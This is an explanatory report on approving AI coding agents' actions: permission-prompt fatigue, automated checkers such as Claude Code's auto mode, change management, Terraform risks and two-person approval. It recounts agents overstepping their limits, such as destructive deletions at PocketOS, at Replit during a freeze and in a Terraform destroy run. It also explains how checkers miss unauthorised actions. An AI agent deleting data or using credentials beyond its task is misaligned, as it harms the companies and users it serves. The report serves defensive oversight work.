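Before AI agents, browsers already warned people about suspicious websites, and phones asked them to approve what an app could use. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research on both. Phone users paid limited attention to permissions and often misunderstood them, and people who saw the same warning repeatedly noticed it less, an effect known as habituation. But the presentation of a warning also changed how people responded, so better prompts can help.

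Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't necessarily indicate fatigue, because a careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve, though a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command does.

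Anthropic ran a more informative experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue made a large difference, but even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. They worked in a test environment with no project of their own at risk, so a developer at a real company might look harder. Anthropic also ran the experiment to justify replacing these prompts with its own automatic checker. Even so, the approval rate is high enough that a company shouldn't assume its engineers read what they approve.

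### What developers say they do

Developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers were. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said "I'm not going to read anything" when recalling work under a three-hour deadline.

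About 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. 69.2% said they are less likely to let an agent delete files, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. One interviewee, whose agent had asked to delete the computer's C drive, prefers to do any justified deletion by hand.

These are self-reports from volunteers, and people probably overstate their own care, but the answers still show what developers look for. Besides the risk of an action, they consider whether it fits the task, and 67.3% said they are less likely to approve a request that doesn't. The PocketOS deletion should have failed that test, since the agent's task was in staging and nobody had asked it to delete anything. An engineer could have noticed the mismatch from the word "volumeDelete" without knowing what the volume held.

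### What a thousand prompts cost

Yan's participants took 142.1 seconds to answer 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one request in 1,000 is harmful. To meet one harmful request, a person then has to spend

1,000 × 8 seconds = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

answering prompts, and may approve the harmful one anyway. If people refuse 59.6% of harmful requests, as they did in Yan's experiment when they judged every action, each one they stop costs about 3.7 hours. If they refuse 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, it costs about 16 hours.

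Sixteen hours of review to stop one mistake is worthwhile if it saves a company's only copy of its database, but not if it saves a scratch file. The time spent per mistake stopped also rises with the number of prompts, because people pay less attention as they answer more of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) gives an example in which a guard that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day has a worse outcome than one that sends five. The example comes from a model of fatigue, not from observing real reviewers, but it agrees with the decline that Anthropic measured.

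Most agent products rely on asking the user for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Fifteen of the 21 systems ask for approval while the agent works, 16 let the user set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let the user write rules. None of the designs reviewed provides strong protection while requiring little effort from the user. An "always allow" button, for example, saves effort but gradually widens what the agent may do. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

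Wang and colleagues argue that human participation is essential, partly because no production system they examined used a model to check whether actions match the user's intent. That reason soon became outdated, as other researchers were already testing such a checker in Claude Code that month. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the checker is now part of the mode Claude Code starts in by default on every plan.

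### How an automatic permission checker works

Claude Code's checker belongs to a setting called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it sorts each action the agent proposes:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, on the theory that the user can review them through version control.
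3. Everything else, including terminal commands and web requests, goes to a separate language model. The model first gives a one-word verdict, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If the verdict is to block, the model considers the action again and reasons before deciding.

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the checker into approving something, and removes command output because an attacker could plant instructions there. As a result, if an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's ID or invented it.

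When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user. If no user is available, it ends the session.

One of Anthropic's examples closely resembles the PocketOS incident. An agent hits a login error and starts searching configuration files for other tokens, and the checker is supposed to block the search. At PocketOS, the checker would have had a second chance to block the agent when it sent the web request that deleted the volume. But an agent that came across the token while reading files for another reason would have passed the first step without any check.

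Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and found that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The quick first verdict alone missed only 6.6% of these actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. The reasoning step therefore prevents most of the unnecessary blocks but makes the checker somewhat less safe.

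In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, the checker could mistake a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) for permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

Anthropic later gave the checker the same dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers had received. The checker blocked 89% of them, however long the session had run. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users could choose their mode and the sample excludes unflagged sessions.

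### When the request is ambiguous

Checkers do much worse when the user hasn't said exactly what the agent may change. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel a stale job for a certain ticket when other people have jobs with similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and the researchers checked each one against a list of permitted targets.

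Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions, partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which the checker doesn't review. In the simulation, the list of stored files was a file in the project folder, so an agent that couldn't find the proper deletion command could edit the list instead. Editing a local file doesn't delete anything from real cloud storage, so the checker's performance on the actions it did review is more relevant here. It missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

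Ji and colleagues emphasise that these rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, while AmPermBench places permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The benchmark is a fair test of a hard situation, which an infrastructure team could easily create with a request like "clean up the old volumes".

Yang, Zhou and colleagues explain many of the misses in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026). They ran the same 128 requests through newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, whose checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions. But for 132 of the 143 such actions, the rule that put them out of scope appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete stale files without saying that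 only the user's own files were eligible, which a colleague might have known or asked about.

Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence naming the permitted environment, owner and component, and had the checkers review the same actions again. Both kinds of error fell sharply. When the agents repeated the tasks with these sentences in their instructions, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs, so stating the scope helped the agents at least as much as the checkers.

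Using a stronger model as the checker didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to reduce Claude Code's misses from ten in 24 to one. But Opus refused to give a verdict in all 197 cases that reached the reasoning step, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Opus also blocked far more legitimate actions.

The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Users would have to write such sentences themselves, and Yang and colleagues didn't test incomplete or incorrect ones. Some errors remained even when the rules were explicit. In one run, Codex rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and medium risk but approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A checker for destructive operations should not approve an action that lacks authorisation, however low it rates the risk.

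Company-wide policy rules can supply some of the missing information in advance. Beno's rules, for example, improved greatly once they included examples and counterexamples. For a gate, noticing that an action is hazardous matters more than naming every hazard. In Beno's tests, the seven best models completely missed between 2.6% and 7.3% of hazardous actions when given one-sentence definitions, but only 0.5% to 1.3% when given examples. When Beno cut off very long commands after 16 kilobytes, detection dropped by 9 to 39 percentage points for most models, though the test included only 20 such commands.

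| Test | Checker | Bad actions missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions | Claude Code | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | Claude Code, reviewed actions only | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, scope unstated | Claude Code | 67% | 42% |
| | Codex | 92% | 10% |
| | Qwen Code | 80% | 29% |
| Yang and colleagues, scope stated | Claude Code | 8% | 2% |
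| | Codex | 20–26% | 3% |
| | Qwen Code | 20% | 2% |
| Beno, definitions only | Jev 1.14 | 3.1% | 30.6% |
| Beno, definitions and examples | Jev 1.14 | 1.3% | 4.8% |

(Yang and colleagues repeated the original decisions to get a fair baseline, which is why some of the rates with unstated scope differ slightly from those of the first run.)

The rows measure different things, so it would be a mistake to rank the products by them. Beno's synthetic cases mostly tested only whether the checker could recognize a hazardous property in an action, while AmPermBench tests the harder judgment of whether this user had permitted this target. Comparisons within each study are more reliable, and in both studies the checker improved when someone wrote down the limits.

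### What people miss and what models miss

In Anthropic's experiment, the checker blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the checker let through. The testers apparently hadn't read or thought about commands whose danger was plain from the text. A model reads every command and doesn't tire, so it has a large advantage on this kind of request.

The experiment doesn't show whether people or models judge ambiguous requests better. None of these studies gave AmPermBench's tasks to people. An engineer often knows things that the checker doesn't, such as which database customers use and which branches belong to a colleague on holiday. But the engineer has to remember them when approving the request, perhaps after dozens of other prompts that afternoon.

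Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and when it first described auto mode, it said the checker was no substitute for careful human review of such changes. Its own testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, but the advice is defensible if such reviews are rare and the reviewer knows the system and has a stake in the outcome. No study covered here measured reviews under those conditions, so a company that follows the advice is relying on judgement more than evidence.

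### What improves decisions

Fewer prompts should help. In the earlier illustration, one request in 1,000 is harmful. If a checker wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless ones, a person reviews about four false alarms plus the harmful request, or about five questions instead of 1,000. That takes less than a minute. But the person never sees harmful requests that the checker misses, so a team should send certain operations, such as deleting a production volume, to a person whatever the checker decides. Judging by Yan's model filter, people may still approve the requests they receive.

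Reviewers also need to know what a command will do. In 31 of the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effects. For instance, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated container without network access before anyone approves it. Caper records which files the command changes and which connections it attempts. A model reviewer then receives the user's task and a short report of these effects. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the container to its earlier state and tells the agent why.

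One study tested whether a report of a command's effects helps a reviewer decide whether to block it. The study used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, each paired with a harmless twin that had the same request and command. Without the report, the reviewer blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When a model predicted the effects instead, harm fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer again blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

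In one case, a user asked for a database migration, but the migration command also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode approved the command. Caper's reviewer blocked it because the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

This is good evidence that model reviewers benefit. People probably would too, but the experiment didn't include any. Caper also can't rehearse an operation on somebody else's servers. For the PocketOS deletion, it would have recorded an attempted connection to Railway but not what the request would delete, which only Railway could have supplied.

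Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether an action is reversible and how to recover from it, with stronger warnings for irreversible actions. Their interviewees already consider reversibility but usually have to guess. A prompt for the PocketOS deletion could have warned that nobody at the company would be able to restore the volume, which should make even someone who thought it was a staging volume hesitate. Nobody has tested whether such a line changes decisions. For actions that are easy to reverse, it may be better to skip the prompt and offer an undo.

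The researchers also suggest letting users refuse an entire approach as well as a single command. After one interviewee denied several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. An engineer who refuses to let an agent delete a volume through Railway's API presumably doesn't want it deleted through the command-line tool either.

A team can also test its own reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, rotating people between tasks, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from an approval. A company could occasionally send its engineers a fake request to delete a production database. If they approve it, the company learns, without losing any data, that its gate doesn't work.

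## Change management before and with AI agents

An engineer who gets a permission prompt has a few seconds to work out what a command is for, what it will affect and whether this is a good time to run it. In change management, people do that work before anyone touches the live system. US chemical plants have had to work this way since the 1990s, and banks and government agencies have their own versions.

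### One change from request to rollback

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency, covers changes to computer systems in controls CM-3 to CM-5. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, has a management-of-change rule for plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals. Before any change, the plant must address the change's technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, the time it needs and who must authorise it.

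Suppose PocketOS wants to delete an old staging volume that it is still paying for. Under rules like these, the change would go roughly as follows:

1. *Request.* An engineer writes down which volume should go and why. "Nothing uses it" is a reason that someone else can check.
2. *Impact assessment.* Someone looks for services that still use the volume and for backups that would disappear with it. CM-4 requires an analysis of security and privacy effects before the change and, in a stricter version, in a separate test environment.
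3. *Approval.* A person with authority over the system agrees or refuses. CM-3 requires the company to document the decision.
4. *Scheduled execution.* The engineer deletes the volume during a change window, a set period for making changes. For a small firm this might be Tuesday morning, when everyone is at work.
5. *Verification.* The engineer checks that staging still runs and that production hasn't changed.
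6. *Rollback.* If something has broken, the engineer follows the recovery steps in the request.

The PocketOS agent went straight to the fourth step, on a Friday afternoon.

A deletion can be rolled back only if a usable copy exists. The request should therefore name the copy and estimate how long a restore would take, so that the approver knows whether the deletion can be undone.

A company can formally follow all six steps and still leave a way to bypass them. The basic text of CM-3 requires review and approval, but requiring software to "prohibit changes to the system until designated approvals are received" is an optional enhancement. According to CSF Tools' *CM-3*, NIST includes that enhancement only in its baseline for high-impact systems. CM-5 requires limits on who can make changes, and these limits matter more than the approval form when an agent has a powerful token.

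### What the agent does at each step

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of AI agents in IT operations, separate the authority to propose a change from the authority to carry it out. An agent can draft a change without being able to apply it. Applied to the six steps, that gives a division of labour like this:

| Step | The agent's part | Who or what does the rest |
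|---|---|---|
| Request | Writes it, with the target and the reason | The system's owner confirms the reason |
| Impact assessment | Searches code and logs for anything that uses the target | The provider or a separate program lists what the change would remove |
| Approval | None | A person, or a rule that the agent can't edit |
| Execution | Asks for the approved change to run | A pipeline runs it with credentials that the agent can't read |
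| Verification | Runs the agreed checks | Monitoring that the agent can't switch off |
| Rollback | Prepares the steps | A person decides, if the rollback would itself remove data |

Agents are well suited to the first two rows, which people find tedious and tend to rush. An agent can search every configuration file for a volume's ID in a minute. But agents also misjudge what a call will affect, so the approver needs both the agent's summary and a list taken directly from the live system.

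This division is sensible but largely untested. Bilal and colleagues found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less for agents that change configurations or run without supervision.

### Changes that need no fresh approval

Nobody could run a company if every restart needed all six steps. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, sorts changes into three types, which Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university's guide for its own staff, summarises:

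- *Standard changes* are routine and low-risk. They follow a documented procedure and have approval in advance.
- *Normal changes* need assessment and approval each time, in proportion to their risk.
- *Emergency changes* have to happen as soon as possible, for example to resolve a major incident.

ServiceNow's *Change types* adds that a standard change should be frequent, with repeatable steps and a proven history of success. An agent's steps often aren't repeatable, because it may write different commands each time it does the same job. A company can make them repeatable by approving a fixed script that the agent may run but not edit.

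For PocketOS, one entry on the list might let an agent start a script that deletes staging volumes. The script would delete at most ten volumes a night, and only those that the test system created and that no service has used for a week. It would check these conditions itself, and the entry would expire after three months unless somebody renewed it. Anything outside the entry would be a normal change, however similar it seemed to the agent.

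OSHA's guidance for chemical plants lets operators adjust a process freely within set limits of pressure, temperature and flow, but any operation outside those limits needs a management-of-change review. Similarly, a company could let an agent run between two and ten copies of a web server without asking.

The chemical rule also exempts a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a worn valve for one that meets the same specification. OSHA (2006) confirmed in a letter that the management-of-change rule doesn't require employers to keep records proving that a replacement was in kind. The exemption works for a crashed container, but it is dangerous for anything that stores data. A new database can have the same version, size and settings as the old one and still be empty. An agent that deletes a faulty volume and creates another could accurately report that it had replaced the volume with an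 identical one. A company should therefore keep data stores off its list of standard replacements. Software can easily log every replacement, so the company also has little reason to follow OSHA in not requiring records.

### Emergency changes and emergency access

Emergency changes get a shorter review, so people in a hurry have a reason to label their changes as emergencies. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a study by the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, covers more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Emergency changes made up 3 to 5% of the total, but some firms labelled almost 20% of their changes as emergencies.

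Surprisingly, emergency changes were no more likely to cause a new incident than changes overall (1.5% compared with 1.6%). The regulator suggests that firms may have been more careful in emergencies, or that nobody recorded a new incident because one was already open. The figure is weak support for skipping review, especially since it doesn't measure how serious the incidents were.

An agent should not be able to declare an emergency. It can report that a disk is nearly full or a login has failed, but an engineer should decide whether that justifies the faster route. The credential mismatch at PocketOS was in staging, so presumably no customer was waiting for the repair.

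Emergency access gives extra permissions to whoever is handling an incident. For an agent, the engineer on call could issue a credential for the affected service that expires after 30 minutes. The provider would log every call the agent made with it, and someone would read the log the next day. Most urgent repairs involve restarting, rerouting or adding capacity, so the credential can usually exclude permission to delete data.

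The expiry has to be automatic. OSHA warns in its guidance that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes in chemical plants, and that they tend to become permanent without a time limit. The broad tokens that people create to get past an error have the same problem.

### A freeze in words and a freeze in permissions

A freeze is a period when a company allows no changes to its systems, or only emergency ones. Shops often have a freeze before a holiday sale.

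The deletion at Replit in July 2025 happened during a freeze, as Fortune reported that year. Jason Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes without permission, but it could still write to the production database. The freeze was only text in the agent's instructions, like Summer Yue's request to OpenClaw.

Replit then announced that it would automatically separate development and production databases, and that it was working on a planning-only mode for the agent. Both measures restrict what the agent can do, regardless of its instructions.

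NIST covers enforced freezes in an enhancement to CM-3. The enhancement requires an organisation to "prevent or restrict changes" in circumstances the organisation defines, and NIST notes that automated mechanisms can enforce this. To apply this to an agent, a company would switch the agent's production credentials to read-only when the freeze begins and configure the release pipeline to reject new jobs. Blocking the pipeline alone would not have helped PocketOS, because its agent called Railway directly. A company can test the freeze by having the agent attempt a harmless change, such as adding a label to a server, and checking that the attempt fails.

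Even an enforced freeze may not stop jobs scheduled earlier. If an agent shortened a backup retention period on Thursday and the freeze began on Friday, the nightly clean-up could still delete the old backups during the freeze.

### How a renamed database becomes a deleted one

Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, lets a team review a change before it happens. Engineers write text files that describe the databases, networks and servers that should exist. Terraform compares these with its state file, a record of the resources it manages, and works out what to create, change or destroy. The command "terraform plan" does a dry run, which prints these steps without carrying them out, and "terraform apply" carries them out.

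Smith (2026), in *A Terraform Rename Shouldn't Delete Your Database*, relates a scenario from the founders of Encore, a company that sells another way of managing infrastructure. An agent tidies up some resource names, the edit looks cosmetic, and a reviewer types "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). The rename then destroys a production database. The scenario is hypothetical and helps to sell Encore's product, but Terraform really does work this way:

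1. The state file links the name "main_db" to the real production database.
2. The agent changes the name in the text file to "customer_db".
3. Terraform finds "main_db" in its state file but not in the text, so it plans to destroy that database.
4. It finds "customer_db" in the text but not in its state file, so it plans to create a new one.

The plan ends with a line like "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". Running it would replace the company's database with an empty one under a new name.

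When an agent renames a production database's resource in Terraform, a reviewer who reads only the edited text sees one changed word and can miss that the plan would destroy the database. The agent can fix this by adding a "moved" block, which tells Terraform that both names refer to the same resource, so the new plan will destroy nothing. Terraform's prevent_destroy setting makes it reject any plan that would destroy the protected resource, but it doesn't help with a rename because Terraform looks for the setting under the old name, which no longer has an entry.

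Reading the plan is useful only if that plan is the one that runs. If someone approves a plan and a pipeline then starts an ordinary "terraform apply", Terraform works out a new plan, which may differ from the approved one. Terraform can avoid this by saving a plan to a file and later applying that exact file. With an agent, the process could look like this:

1. The agent edits the text files. It has no production credentials.
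2. A pipeline creates the plan, saves it and publishes a readable copy.
3. A separate program searches the plan for steps that destroy anything that stores data. If it finds one, it sends the plan to a named reviewer with a warning at the top.
4. The reviewer approves that file, much as an approver would approve one exact API call.
5. The pipeline applies the file with its own credentials. Terraform refuses if its state has changed since it made the plan.
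6. The pipeline runs "terraform plan" again, which should find nothing left to do.

The refusal in the fifth step protects against changes in Terraform's state file, but not against changes in how people use a resource. If a customer starts using a supposedly idle database after the reviewer approves its removal, the state file doesn't change, so Terraform will still destroy the database. A plan that destroys data should therefore expire quickly.

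### Grigorev's course platform

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* is an unusually frank account by Alexey Grigorev, who writes a newsletter as alexeyondata, of losing a course platform's infrastructure on the night of 26 February 2026. The incident didn't involve a rename, so it tests whether reviewing plans would help with a different mistake.

Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a new website to AWS. Claude advised keeping the site separate from the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, which held two and a half years of students' work, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the Terraform state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing infrastructure, and when Claude ran the plan and then applied it, Terraform began building everything again. Grigorev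 noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

Grigorev asked Claude to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the Terraform folder from the old computer. Claude unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. Claude then proposed running "terraform destroy" as "cleaner and simpler" than removing the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it proceed. The command ran with automatic approval and destroyed the database, the network and the servers. AWS found a copy of the database that Grigorev couldn't see, and restored it about 24 hours later.

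Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the database was still intact at that point, and there were two later chances to save it. The long list in the first plan alerted Grigorev. The warning came too late to prevent the duplicates only because Claude applied the plan without waiting for anyone to read it.

Before the second command, Grigorev agreed to a method without seeing a list of targets. A saved plan for the destruction would have listed the production database. Grigorev might not have recognised it at eleven at night, because the duplicates came from the same text files and may have had similar names. A creation date beside each item would have helped, since anything more than an hour old couldn't be a duplicate.

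A saved plan to remove the duplicates might also have helped if Grigorev had approved it before Claude replaced the state file, because Terraform would have rejected it afterwards. If Claude had made the plan after the replacement, only a careful reader could have caught the mistake.

Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and now reviews every plan and carries out destructive actions personally. The state file is now in shared storage, so changing laptops can't leave Terraform without it again. For one person with one platform, this is probably the best arrangement. A company that makes dozens of changes a day can use a pipeline to keep a similar separation between agents and the execution of changes, without an engineer typing every command.

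### A reviewed deletion that removed 883 customer sites

Atlassian, which makes workplace software such as Jira, followed most of the steps above and still deleted 883 customer sites in 23 minutes (Atlassian, 2022). No AI agent was involved. On 5 April 2022, its engineers were using an existing script to remove an outdated app from customers' sites. The team that requested the deletion was supposed to supply the IDs of the app but supplied the IDs of the whole sites. The API accepted both kinds and deleted whatever the ID referred to.

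Three checks failed to catch the mistake:

- A colleague reviewed the script, but the review looked at which part of the API the script called and how. Nobody checked what the IDs referred to.
- Engineers tested the script in staging. The production IDs didn't exist there, so the test couldn't have revealed that they were wrong.
- The team first ran the script on 30 production sites, and it worked perfectly. The IDs for those 30 came from before the misunderstanding and were correct.

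Verification was slow too. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script deleted the sites through a standard workflow, and Atlassian first learned of the problem from a customer's support ticket eight minutes after the script started. Some customers had no service for up to 14 days. Atlassian froze all code changes on 8 April, partly so that new changes wouldn't interfere with the recovery.

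All the checks covered the script, but the mistake was in its input. A script with a good record and a successful trial run would easily have qualified as a standard change, so the approval should have covered the list of targets as well as the procedure. A preview that converted each ID into a name and a type would have shown 883 lines beginning with "site" where the reviewer expected "app". The trial run should also have used a sample from the final list.

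An agent could make the same mistake by looking up the wrong kind of ID, even without a misunderstanding between teams. The reviewer would then see 883 meaningless strings, much like the volume ID at PocketOS. Atlassian later let fewer of its services carry out deletions, which would limit an agent as well as a script.

### Whether review can keep up with agents

Agents can propose changes faster than people can read them. If a person has to approve each one, either the agents wait or the approval becomes a formality. There is good evidence that this happens with ordinary code.

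*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was making about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

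| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that each person has a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and that reviewers mostly approve extra work quickly. But some approvals without comment were surely careful, since good code may not need any.

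The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that the measure misses outages and slower kinds of damage. It is even less reassuring about deletions, because a lost database wouldn't appear in a count of reversed code changes. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI, and didn't look at infrastructure operations.

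*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar but less uniform pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. For contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", presumably people running many agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

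Traditional approval boards are unpromising. DORA, a software delivery research programme at Google, reported in 2019 that approval by a board or a senior manager outside the team slowed delivery, and found no evidence that it was associated with fewer failed changes. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, as quoted by Kosli, also found that external approval had "no correlation with change fail rate". Slow approval also encourages teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier.

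The UK regulator's figures also raise doubts about boards. Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected none in 2019. Yet 3.8% of major changes caused incidents, more than twice the overall rate. The boards could still have been useful, since teams may have abandoned weak proposals before the meeting and major changes are harder.

DORA's finding has a similar limitation. Companies with unstable systems often respond by adding approvals, so the association between heavy approval and poor performance may partly reflect poor performance leading to more approvals. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management correlates strongly with better availability, but that sending every change to a board doesn't correlate with either better availability or fewer failures. The evidence is therefore against indiscriminate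 approval by outsiders, not against review. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change, that automated tests catch errors early, and that the ordinary process be fast enough to use in emergencies.

None of this research looked separately at changes that destroy data. Most of the failed changes counted in a survey can be fixed by rolling back to the previous version, and deletions are so rare that they would hardly affect the average. A safeguard could therefore be worth having for deletions even if it made no difference to the overall failure rate.

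The objection holds for reviewing every change, but it is much weaker for destructive ones. If each reviewer has time to think hard about only a few changes a month, the removal of a production database should be one of them. A program can find many of these cases without judgement, by searching Terraform plans for steps that destroy data stores or by counting a script's targets. He and colleagues likewise advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to track the code that people no longer read.

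Having a reviewer read the plan for every destructive change works only while such changes are rare. An agent that builds a fresh test environment for every task may destroy hundreds of databases a day, too many for anyone to review. These deletions can go on the list of standard changes if the pipeline records which resources the agent created for the task and lets it destroy only those.

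## Two-person approval

Two-person approval requires two authorised people to agree to an operation before it runs, because even a careful reviewer can wrongly approve a deletion.

NIST calls two-person approval "dual authorization". *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, on myctrl.tools, reproduces the NIST control that requires "the approval of two authorized individuals" before certain commands or actions run. Each organisation chooses which ones. NIST also suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* covers a related control for system changes, CM-5(4), which is stricter about who qualifies as an approver. Both people need the skill to judge whether the change correctly implements what the organisation approved, so a manager who can't interpret a deletion request wouldn't qualify. Both are also accountable for the change.

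Several common arrangements resemble two-person approval but give weaker protection:

- *Code review.* A colleague approves the text of a change before it reaches production. AWS recommends this for coding agents on its security blog. But Atlassian's reviewer approved a script without checking the IDs it would delete, and an agent that calls an API directly leaves no code to review.
- *One person approving twice.* An engineer might confirm a deletion in the harness and again in the provider's dashboard, perhaps from another account. This can catch a slip of the hand, but an engineer who wrongly believes a volume belongs to staging will believe it both times.
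- *A requester who counts as one of the two.* When an engineer asks and a colleague agrees, two people have thought about the deletion. When an agent asks and an engineer agrees, only one has.

It's less clear whether the engineer who gave the agent its task should count as one of the approvers. That engineer may share the agent's assumptions, so a company that wants two fresh opinions should choose two other people. To enforce this, the approval system needs a record of who each agent is working for. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon gives every agent its own identity, so its logs record that "this agent did this on behalf of Eric". A company with such records could bar Eric from approving that agent's requests.

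### How AWS and Azure hold an operation

AWS (2025) introduced multi-party approval for certain isolated backup stores, which it calls logically air-gapped vaults. The main purpose is recovery. AWS explains on its storage blog that if an attacker takes over a company's main account, a team of trusted people can still approve access to the backups by another route. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* describes how an access request stays pending until the team approves it in a separate portal. Since May 2026, AWS (2026) has also required each approver to enter a six-digit code sent by email, so an agent that controls an approver's browser can't vote unless it can also read the approver's email.

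Microsoft's equivalent for its Azure cloud, multi-user authorization, does cover deletion. It relies on separation of duties, dividing rights so that nobody can complete a sensitive operation alone. The backup administrator controls the vault, and someone else controls an object called Resource Guard. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* explains that a critical operation succeeds only if the administrator has sufficient permissions on both.

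| | AWS multi-party approval | Azure multi-user authorization |
|---|---|---|
| What the product holds | A request for access to isolated backups | Deleting backup data, shortening the period for undoing deletions, or removing the protection itself |
| Who approves | Several members of an approval team | The owner of the Resource Guard |
| Does the requester count as one of the two? | No, the team decides | Yes |
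| If approvers are absent | The request stays pending | The administrator lacks the permission and can't proceed |

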